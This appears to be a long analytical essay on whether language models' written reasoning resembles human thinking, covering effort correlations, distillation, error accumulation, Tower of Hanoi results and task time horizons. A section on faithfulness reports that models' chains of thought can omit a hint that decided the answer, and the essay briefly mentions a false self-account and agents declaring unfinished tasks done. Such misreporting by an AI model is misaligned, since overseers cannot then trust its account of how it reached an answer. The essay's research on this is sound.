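When a model writes out its reasoning, the text often reads like a transcript of someone thinking. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qı̄ng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample in which DeepSeek-R1 works out forty-two minus eighty-six. R1 notes that 86 is the larger number, so the answer must be negative. It calculates that 86 − 42 is 44, concludes that the answer is −44, tries the problem again on a number line and decides to double-check. A person might do much the same. But R1 learned from a huge amount of text by people working things out, so it could have picked up the style of human deliberation without the order of the steps or the effort that goes into each.

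### Tokens and seconds

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared the effort that people and models spend on the same problems. They measured response times for people. For models, they counted the tokens in the chain of thought, because a model's running time depends mostly on its hardware. The table gives six of the seven kinds of problem they used, with the accuracy figures that Hu and colleagues list.

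| Task | What the person or model has to do | People tested | People's accuracy | R1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Work out 42 − 86 | 60 (both formats) | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Arithmetic in words | Work out forty-two minus eighty-six | 60 (both formats) | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Syllogisms | Judge whether a conclusion follows | 24 | 84.6% | 100.0% |
| Formal logic | Judge whether a set of formulas is consistent | 84 | 83.9% | 100.0% |
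| Relations | Combine comparisons such as "less patient than Travis" | 310 | 72.1% | 94.2% |
| Intuition | Read a short story and judge, for example, how someone felt | 58 | 81.6% | 88.9% |

The seventh task used puzzles from the ARC challenge, in which the solver must infer how one coloured grid turns into another and apply the same change to a new grid. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that these puzzles required the most effort from both people and models, and arithmetic the least.

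Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report an average correlation between R1's token counts and human response times of 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 across them. Within a task, then, R1 tended to write more on the particular syllogisms or sums that took people longer. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation, so much of what made one problem slower than another for people didn't show up in R1's token counts. The second figure compares whole tasks and rests on only seven averages. When Hu and Wang left out the grid puzzles and repeated the comparison on two other models, the correlation was about 0.89.

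Some of the match between people and models across tasks may come from the length of the text. In Hu and Wang's ordering, the stories in the intuition task take more effort than formal logic, although judging how a disappointed diner feels is not a harder problem. The stories are much longer, so people need more time to read them and a model has more details to mention.

### What the token count measures

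In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, a letter to the journal that published the study, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) raise a stronger objection. They varied how much reasoning gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed it altogether. This hardly affected the model's accuracy on five of the six.

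MIT News had drawn a parallel with people, who would probably fail at a hard problem if they had to answer instantly. The parallel evidently doesn't hold for this model on most of these tasks. It could get the answers within a forward pass or a very short text, so the length of its reasoning can't measure how much work the answer required. To explain why that length still correlates with people's response times, Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learn from data in which harder problems come with longer worked solutions, and reproduce that pattern. This doesn't require anyone to have recorded response times, because people write more about problems they find hard, and their text therefore carries some evidence of their effort.

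They also found that the model wrote about as much for sums with single-digit numbers as for sums with two-digit numbers, which take people longer. Hu and Wang examined arithmetic more closely, comparing easier and harder sums in four ways, such as with and without carrying. Two models wrote more for the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. But those comparisons reuse the same sums at three settings for reasoning effort, and the settings barely changed what the models wrote on arithmetic, so there are only about 16 separate results. The comparisons also show only which sums the models wrote more for, whereas Vankov's complaint was about how much more.

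Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern. This match is harder to attribute to a general habit of writing more about problems that look harder. It is suggestive, but an effect that is statistically significant in one format and not the other may not really differ between the two.

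Hu and Wang conclude that the match with people is fixed in training and doesn't depend on the effort setting. I think their evidence is too weak to support this. If a setting barely changes how much a model writes, we can learn little from it about what would happen if the model wrote substantially more or less. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive.

Another way to deal with these problems is to use questions whose form doesn't suggest how hard they are, as the form of a syllogism can. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people 40 questions each about the best explanation for a pair of observations. In one example, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two possible explanations are that he jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during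 a performance, and the second is better.

People took longer on longer questions (a correlation of 0.67), so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. After that, the correlations between people and seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, and most were weak. DeepSeek-V3, R1's counterpart without the training in reasoning, had a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for R1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

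Models and people also found the same questions hard. On those that R1 got wrong, people were right 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning about the problems instead of remembering the answers. The errors are evidence against memorization, but a question on which people do no better than guessing may have two reasonable answers. Anyone with ordinary ideas of what is plausible would then miss the official one.

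All three correlations rose when each model's token counts were averaged over several runs with some randomness in each. R1 had ten runs and the other two models had 25, and R1's gain was small enough to be chance. Arthur suggests that averaging lets the models explore different lines of reasoning. Part of the gain probably comes from averaging out noise. The human times were already averages over about 30 people, so comparing them with a single model run was not fair.

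According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied to their critics that the match holds at the rational level, not the algorithmic one. That is, it concerns what problems require of a solver and leaves open which procedure the solver uses. This claim is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that models simulate human thinking, because simulation concerns the procedure.

### Students that copy the reasoning

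R1 learned much of its reasoning from rewards, but many smaller models learn theirs by distillation, which trains them to reproduce a teacher model's chains of thought. Because this is imitation learning applied to reasoning text, researchers can use it to test whether copying written thoughts also passes on the pattern of effort behind them.

Hu and colleagues ran that test on 14 models, using de Varda's human data for every task except the grid puzzles. Six of the models were distilled from R1 and had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights, and six were the same models before distillation.

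| Models | Average accuracy | Correlation with people's response times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 97.2% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.56 |
| Six models before distillation | 85.7% | 0.53 |
| The same six after distillation | 90.0% | 0.34 |

The students became more accurate, but their effort matched human effort less closely than before. The study's title refers to a Chinese idiom about a man who tried to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan, failed, and forgot how he used to walk.

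Hu and colleagues' explanation is based on how training assigns credit. Reward training reinforces a long chain of thought because it led to a right answer. A student model that copies the chain is corrected as much for missing a filler phrase as for missing the step that determines the answer, so it has no way to learn which parts mattered or when to stop.

This explanation can't be quite right, because a reward for the final answer also reinforces the whole attempt, including the filler. A more important difference may be that a model trained with rewards learns from its own successes and failures, so the length of its reasoning can come to fit what is difficult for it. A student model instead copies lengths that suited a much larger model. If the student makes a mistake partway through a sum that is trivial for R1, it needs a correction that R1's text never contained. The study didn't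 separate these explanations. One way to do so would be to train the students with some rewards too and see whether the match recovered.

Hu and colleagues also report that distillation multiplied the number of tokens a model used per unit of accuracy by about 2.44, and argue that students lengthen their answers by the same factor regardless of a problem's difficulty. But a fixed factor would not change the correlation. If a model used to write 100 tokens on an easy problem and 200 on a hard one, and now writes 244 and 488, it still writes twice as much on the hard one. The 2.44 figure describes averages for whole models. For the correlation to fall, the students must have changed which problems they wrote more about.

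A second measure in the study, based only on which problems within a task get more effort, gave a similar result. R1's correlation with people was 0.52, while the average was 0.38 for the models before distillation and 0.21 for the students. The largest student had the lowest correlation, 0.06, even though it got 96.4% of the answers right, so a lack of ability can't fully explain the low correlations.

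After distillation, the students' pattern of effort also resembled the teacher's no better than before, and possibly less. I find this the most informative result in the study, because the length of a chain of thought is part of the text. A student that imitated R1 perfectly would write as much as R1 on every problem, and so would match people as well as R1 does. The students lost the match because they imitated R1 poorly in this respect, although their text looked right and the overall spread of its lengths had moved closer to R1's. So the result doesn't establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that human-like thinking emerges from reinforcement and not from imitation. V3 and the undistilled models had most of R1's match with people without its training in reasoning.

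Other tests suggest that even good reasoning models don't spread their effort as a person following a procedure would. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a benchmark with 250 pairs of maths problems, each pair combined into one question. If a model writes 200 tokens on one problem and 300 on the other, it should write about 500 on the two together. All ten models tested failed to do this. Most did write more as problems got harder, but the smallest model distilled from R1 wrote more on the easier language problems. The benchmark doesn't compare models with people, who may not follow the rule exactly either. Still, the clerk would need roughly as long for two lists on one sheet as for the same lists on separate sheets.

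### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

Deliberation usually includes deciding what to find out as well as what to conclude. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately with a game. The player has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, without knowing how many there will be, and some buttons are hidden in each round. At the end, the player names the button that shows red 90% of the time.

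Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the odd one. If a player presses A twice and sees red both times, the chance that A is the odd one rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 3 × 0.25), or about 52%. If a third press shows green, the chance falls to 18%, because the odd button shows green only one time in ten.

To separate skill at inference from skill at sampling, the researchers asked how often each player would have won if an ideal reasoner had made the final decision from the same evidence. Suppose a player wins 60% of games, the ideal reasoner would have won 70% with that player's evidence, and a near-optimal player who chose every press as well as the final decision would have won 75%. The player then loses 10 percentage points through poor inference and 5 through poor sampling.

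The 46 people who finished their 100 games won about 61% of the time, and GPT-5 mini, the best of the language models, did about as well. Longer chains of thought helped models mainly with inference, where the best models matched or beat people. They helped only a little with sampling, and the top quarter of the human players chose their presses much better than any model. That may be because a model can tally in writing the evidence it already has, but choosing the next press requires planning for a game of unknown length.

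The researchers also fitted a model with four adjustable numbers, representing things such as memory and bias towards certain buttons, to both people and language models. Written reasoning brought the language models' numbers closer to people's and made their beliefs change more like people's during a game. Any two good players would show some of this similarity, because there is only one ideal way to combine the evidence. The four numbers also summarise choices, as the fitted learning rates of earlier models did, so different procedures could produce the same values.

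A comparison of the reasoning itself also found differences. The Decoder describes a human participant who, while planning health care reform, named their strategy, judged the credibility of their sources, regrouped the information and remarked at the end that the outcome surprised them. R1 also broke the problem into parts, but it rarely changed strategy or commented on its own progress. Across the study's tasks, people moved flexibly between ways of representing a problem, while models tended to write long, repetitive chains of reasoning. How often R1 writes "wait" is therefore a poor guide to how often it reconsiders its whole approach.

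### What a model learns from reasoning text

In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced the correct reasoning in one model's training with incorrect or irrelevant reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. If models learn a person's steps from written reasoning, training on wrong steps should have hurt its performance. A model trained only on correct reasoning also sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the right solution. On that task, at least, the models weren't getting their answers by following the steps they wrote.

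*Confidence-aware pseudo-label selection and verifier training for semi-supervised LLM reasoning* reviews experiments in which researchers put worked examples in a model's prompt. Invalid examples could provide much of the benefit of valid ones, and having relevant steps in the right order sometimes mattered more than having correct steps. In other studies, however, irrelevant or inaccurate reasoning hurt performance. The paper also mentions evidence that how well a student model learns may depend as much on whether the text fits its own way of writing as on whether the answers are right. This is consistent with the idea that R1's students copied text that didn't suit them.

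These findings seem to conflict with the experiments on automata, where networks that wrote out each state succeeded and those trained only on final states failed. The difference may depend on what the task requires. William Merrill and colleagues at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of thought, much as filler text helped Claude Opus 4.5. But when an answer depends on more successive steps than the model's layers can handle, and no parallel solution is available, dots aren't enough and the content of the written reasoning has to matter.

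*Thought Cloning* is the clearest case of training on real intermediate states. Its training examples came from a program that solved tasks in a simulated world, with the program's internal state, such as its current subgoal, translated into sentences. A system trained on both the sentences and the actions did better on unfamiliar tasks than one trained only on the actions, which is the result Wyeth would hope for. But the sentences were, by construction, a complete and accurate record of the program's state, and no one can record a person's mental state in the same way.

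Newer work tries to fill in the missing thoughts. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* has a language model guess the thinking behind a piece of text, then trains a model on both the guesses and the text. HumanLM did something similar with descriptions of the beliefs and feelings behind people's replies. The guessed thoughts may make good training material, but like HumanLM's descriptions, they only have to fit the text, and many different trains of thought would fit the same text. Other researchers have tried to give models and artificial agents an inner voice. *Private speech*, which compares a language model with children who talk to themselves, notes that most of this work aims to accomplish particular tasks.

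### Whether the text decides the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. The two main tests are to edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes, and to change something else that affects the answer and see whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Changing a model's written reasoning often has little effect on its answer. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had minimal influence on their answers to maths questions, and that cutting half the steps barely hurt performance. Still, a large share of the steps did have an influence. People also repeat themselves and check things that turn out to be fine, so steps with little influence don't by themselves make a model's reasoning unlike human thinking.

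The second kind of test often uses hints. Suppose a prompt asks for 42 − 86 and mentions that an answer key gives −54. If a model answers −44 without the hint and −54 with it, the hint caused the change. A chain of thought that presents an incorrect subtraction ending in −54, and never mentions the key, omits that cause. Anthropic found in experiments with hints that models' reasoning could omit such influences. *Reasoning for No Reason* points out that the prompts were simpler than much real use, since a model that is given an answer doesn't need to reason.

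Some people consider omissions less damning. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that such experiments refute a claim nobody should have believed, that the answer depends only on the written text. People's answers also depend on more than the explanations they give. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness to incompleteness, since a text can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly.

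This defence shows that written reasoning has some value as evidence. It gives less support to the claim that the text records a human-like process, because the text may leave out what determined the answer. If the model took −54 from the answer key, an accurate account of how to subtract doesn't explain how it got that answer.

*The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense* (Jessica, 2026) describes the related argument that we shouldn't ask more of models than of people, who often can't say how they reached a conclusion either. I agree with applying the same standard to both, but then we shouldn't treat a model's written reasoning as a record of its thinking. Psychologists don't treat people's reports that way, which is why Sternberg measured response times. A person's account and a model's can also be equally unreliable but leave out quite different things.

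### Two views of one subtraction

Some people would object that simulated reasoning is reasoning, just as a simulated subtraction gives the actual difference between two numbers. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes a view close to this. He told Quanta that the model behind OpenAI's solution of a famous geometry problem in May 2026 "is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could look at its chain of thought. But OpenAI had released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so its human style is not good evidence about the original.

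Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that a chain of thought mostly helps a model retrieve something useful from its training, as mumbling can help a person remember, and that the words needn't describe any process. Merrill makes the weaker claim that nothing guarantees a chain of thought is meaningful.

R1's answer to 42 − 86 offers some support to both sides. Its first few sentences form a valid argument that if 86 − 42 is 44, then 42 − 86 is −44. Anyone can check this without knowing how R1 works, and in that sense the reasoning is as real as a proof in a textbook. But the text doesn't show how R1 got 44, and Claude's false account of carrying the 1 is a reason not to guess. R1 then writes of "starting from 42 and moving left 86 steps" on a number line, but instead of taking the steps, it subtracts 42 from 86 again and reports the same 44. As far as the text shows, R1 adopts the style of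 a second method without using one. A person who pictured a number line might at least jump from 42 to 0 and see that 44 steps remained.

Researchers could test whether R1 uses what it writes by changing the first 44 to 34, deleting everything after it and letting R1 continue. If R1 answered −34, it would be using the written figure, and that part of the text would be a working step. If it answered −44, it might be ignoring the text, or it might have read the 34 and corrected the mistake. Researchers could also delete only the number line, which I expect would change nothing.

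Researchers could give people the same working with the same wrong figure in it. Some people would carry on to −34 and others would notice the error, probably more often when it was large or the sum was easy. If R1 caught and missed the same errors as people did, that would be better evidence of a shared process than a match in the number of tokens, because a habit of writing more about harder problems couldn't produce that pattern.

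## How accuracy holds up over many steps

If R1 made a mistake in calculating 42 − 86, only that answer would be wrong. In a calculation with hundreds of steps, everything after the mistake could be wrong too. An emulated person would have to run for much longer, with each thought depending on earlier ones, so errors that hardly show up in tests of single answers could ruin a long run.

### How small errors add up

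If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and nothing corrects mistakes, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.99, the chance of a perfect run falls to one half after about 69 steps. At *p* = 0.999, it takes about 693. In general, the chance falls to *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. Going from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes runs ten times as long. Runs are much shorter if they have to be more reliable. Even at *p* = 0.999, the chance of a perfect run stays above 99% for only ten steps.

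Correcting mistakes lengthens runs in the same way. If a check catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, a model with 99% accuracy per step lasts about as long as a model with 99.9% accuracy without the check.

The chance of finishing a long task without a mistake also depends on whether errors are independent. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine lists in ten but gets a tenth of the steps wrong on the other one. It still averages 99% accuracy per step, but it gets through 69 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, compared with 50% if its errors were independent. But clustered errors are harder to catch by repeating a step, because repeated attempts tend to fail together.

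### When an imitator leaves familiar ground

An imitator's mistakes can take it into situations that its training data never covered. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that its total error can then grow with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings of someone who always stays in the middle of the lane. In familiar positions, it makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step. A mistake takes the car towards the verge, where the recordings contain no examples of how to steer back, so in the worst case every later step is wrong too. A mistake at the first of *T* steps then makes all *T* steps wrong, a mistake at the second makes *T* − 1 steps wrong, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most *ε*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), or *εT*(*T* + 1)/2, a bound that roughly quadruples when the drive is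 twice as long.

Some real tasks come close to this worst case. For example, when a network writes whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even, and computes each state from the previous one it wrote, a single error makes every later state wrong until another error reverses it. The table shows the expected number of wrong states when *ε* is 0.001.

| Steps | If each slip affected only one state | If each state depends on the last |
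|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 |

The worst case assumes that the imitator is useless in unfamiliar situations, as a network that relies on a surface shortcut might be. A simulation should do better, because the person's way of steering would still apply near the edge of the road. But it could still fail as the parity network does, by applying the right procedure to a wrong state.

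Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, reduce the problem by collecting the expert's corrections. They first train the imitator on the expert's own runs. Then they let it act, ask the expert what he would have done in each situation it reached, add his answers to the data and train again. After enough rounds, the imitator's extra loss over *T* steps is roughly *uTε* at most, where *ε* is its error rate in the situations it reaches and *u* is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards.

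A good driver can get back to the middle of the lane within seconds, so *u* is small and the total error grows only in proportion to *T*. If the clerk inherits a wrong balance and can't look back at the entries, he could do every later sum correctly and still give wrong balances to the end. In such a task *u* can be as large as *T*, and the expert's corrections don't improve the guarantee.

This method would be awkward for Wyeth's emulation because the person would have to keep saying what they would do in situations that only the emulation had been in. The person also couldn't keep up if the emulation ran much faster than human thought.

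### When plain imitation is enough

Errors in plain imitation don't always grow quadratically with the number of steps. Suppose an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and his rule is one of a million candidates. Training picks a candidate that fits 1,000 complete recordings of his runs. A candidate that departs from the expert at some point in 2% of runs has a 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of fitting all the recordings, or about two in a billion. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any rule this bad fits them all is below 0.2%.

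This calculation doesn't depend on the length of the runs. If a complete run is worth a fixed amount, such as one successful delivery, the imitator loses at most about 2% of that amount, however long the run is. If every step counts separately, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the length, but not with its square. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who hold the error rate per step fixed. Here that rate falls as the runs get longer, because longer recordings contain more examples of each decision.

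The argument assumes that the expert's rule is among the candidates, that the same rule applies at every step, and that the expert is consistent. If the network could learn a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates would multiply with every step added. If the expert's choices varied, each recording would be weaker evidence against a wrong candidate, and training would need more data. People fit these assumptions poorly, because their choices vary, nobody knows whether any network of practical size can closely match a whole person, and one person can't supply a thousand recordings that each cover a year.

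Language models trained to act as agents seem to drift. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, trained small models to fix software bugs by imitating stronger ones, in runs of up to 80 turns. The further a run went, the more the student's situations differed from the teacher's. The researchers then let the student work alone for a random number of turns, up to 30, before the teacher took over and finished. In one run, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the teacher then found and fixed it. Training on the teacher's part of such runs raised the success rate by 13% to 14%, relative to plain imitation. All the methods compared used only runs that ended with working code, so none was imitation alone.

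### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how long language models can carry out a plan made for them. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and immediately give the new total. The task is like the clerk's, except that the model never has to refuse a withdrawal.

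Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, so the model must have become less accurate as it went on.

One possible reason accuracy falls over many steps is that the prompt keeps getting longer. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, and making the models larger didn't remove this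 effect.

Good prediction of text could produce this behaviour. Suppose half the writers in the training data are careful and get 1% of sums wrong, while the other half are careless and get 30% wrong. After ten correct sums, the writer is probably careful, and the chance of an error in the next sum is 1.9%. If that sum is wrong, the chance of another error rises to 15%. An ideal predictor should make this adjustment when it reads somebody else's work, but when it continues its own, one error makes further errors more likely because the error counts as evidence about who is writing. People who make a mistake in their accounts don't usually infer that they are careless and start making more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also suspect that the effect comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation.

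Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to give correct answers instead of likely continuations, or the models may have attended less to their earlier answers because they worked out each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt also helped models that didn't reason, which supports the second explanation. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

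The researchers also gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reach that accuracy with even four words, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, could with over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error every ten thousand steps.

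These lengths may not match the number of human-like steps a model takes, because it could add up a long list in parallel. A model has less scope to do this with the room-swap documents described earlier, because the order of the swaps matters.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

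Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this puzzle and three others. On small puzzles, the same models without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but every model failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their 64,000-token limit. Giving them an algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

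Complete failure on large puzzles is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The table shows how often a player with a constant error rate would finish without a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A player with 99% accuracy on each move would seem to collapse between five disks and eight, even though it played the same way throughout. Sinha and colleagues interpret the Apple results this way. The models followed a correct plan for many moves before they went wrong, so they didn't lack a plan, and it isn't surprising that giving them one didn't help.

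*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this interpretation more directly. Models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random so that they couldn't recite a memorised solution. The prompt explained that the disk to move is given by the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counting from the right. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. The fit doesn't exclude other explanations, but it shows that a sudden breakdown in reasoning isn't needed to explain the failures.

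*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects to the tests. Models can run out of room to write the answer, and they may cut it short because they have some awareness of this limit. Some of the puzzles had no solution. In one, six or more pairs of people can't cross a river in a boat that holds three without breaking the rules about who may be left with whom. The *Comment* adds that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty.

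The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive where it applies, since no model should lose marks for failing to solve them. The output limit explains less. If a move takes ten tokens to write, 64,000 tokens are enough for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi, but the models already failed almost every time beyond five or six disks. The limit could matter for those smaller puzzles only if the models also wrote hundreds of tokens of working for each move. Accumulated errors better explain the Tower of Hanoi failures, though they don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

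None of this settles whether the models solve the puzzle as people do. A person dictating 1,023 moves from memory would also make mistakes, and would probably need physical disks to keep track.

### A million steps by voting

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve a 20-disk puzzle. The system made all 1,048,575 required moves correctly.

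Their system calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new positions. The system repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new positions on to the next call. The prompt never includes a long history of the model's own answers, so earlier mistakes can't influence the model in the way Sinha and colleagues found.

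If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, voting picks a wrong move about once in a billion steps, so a run of a million steps fails about once in a thousand attempts. Without voting, the run would have practically no chance of success. The required lead, *k*, grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

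The formula assumes that errors in different votes are independent, but Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. The system therefore discarded long or badly formatted answers and generated new ones, but one step still needed 18 rounds.

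Voting on each step was essential. When Sinha and colleagues let models vote on complete answers to long sums, accuracy improved only slightly.

The system passes through every intermediate state of the algorithm, so in this report's terms it simulates the algorithm. But the model didn't learn to do this from examples of solved puzzles. The researchers chose the strategy, divided it into moves and decided what each call should pass to the next.

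Keeping an emulated person accurate in the same way would be hard, because the method needs a short, complete description of the current state, and nobody can write one for a person. The method also needs the right answer to be the most common one. A vote among ten copies of someone deciding whether to apologise would pick the most typical decision every time, but real people sometimes choose the less typical one. For the same reason, the weakest Maia models can play better chess than the people they imitate.

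### Tasks that take people hours

Unlike puzzles, most work has no known number of steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from the AI evaluation organisation METR, therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

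| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from January 2026, when METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the last figure is only a lower bound. Part of the difficulty, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), is that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. A test with too few hard tasks can't locate the point at which a model starts to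 fail.

A model with a 12-hour horizon completes only half of its 12-hour tasks. If its chance of failure were constant over time, it would complete 90% of tasks lasting about 1 hour 50 minutes and 99% of tasks lasting about 10 minutes. Real failures may not follow this pattern, but anyone who wanted an emulation to be right 99% of the time would have to plan for a horizon far shorter than 12 hours.

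*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes the number of steps a task needs from how much text a model can read at once and from whether a system keeps information between sessions. A model can have plenty of room in its prompt and still lose track of an earlier decision, declare an unfinished task done, or drift from its goal.

Time horizons are good evidence that a model can complete long tasks, but weak evidence about whether it simulates human thinking. They are measured in the hours a person would need, and the model may take a different number of steps in a different order. Scoring depends on the result, so a program that works counts as a success however the model wrote it. The model can also run its code, read the error message and try again. Such checks stop errors from accumulating even if the model's own accuracy per step is mediocre.

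### What reward training adds

Reinforcement learning addresses the weakness Ross and Bagnell identified, because the model trains in situations its own actions lead to. If it makes an early mistake and still finishes the task, the reward makes that recovery more likely next time, without an expert having to demonstrate it.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of such training, describes different roles for the two methods. Imitation teaches a model the form of a task, including formats it would never invent, and the team's search agent needed this before its attempts were good enough to score. But according to the account, imitation doesn't teach a model why the expert's path was good or what to do when no example fits. The account also claims that an imitator can at best match its demonstrator, which Maia shows is too strong.

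Rewarding the final result can also teach bad habits. Lauffer and colleagues fine-tuned student models on their own complete, successful runs, and performance could still get much worse. Some of those runs repeated nearly identical actions many times before succeeding, such as reading a file piece by piece, and the students learned to do this even more. The problem might be less severe with reinforcement learning proper, which also penalises failed attempts.

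Recent systems for long tasks mostly combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *KLong* (2026) first trains a model to imitate long runs cut into shorter pieces, then uses reinforcement learning with gradually longer time limits. *R-Horizon* (2025) joins separate problems into chains and rewards models for solving them. *ReflectPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach recovery from errors, and reports that its agents can notice and correct their own mistakes to some extent. These results show that the combination works, but not how far imitation alone would have got. Comparing V3 with R1 doesn't answer this either, because in Sinha's test R1 also had the advantage of writing out its reasoning.

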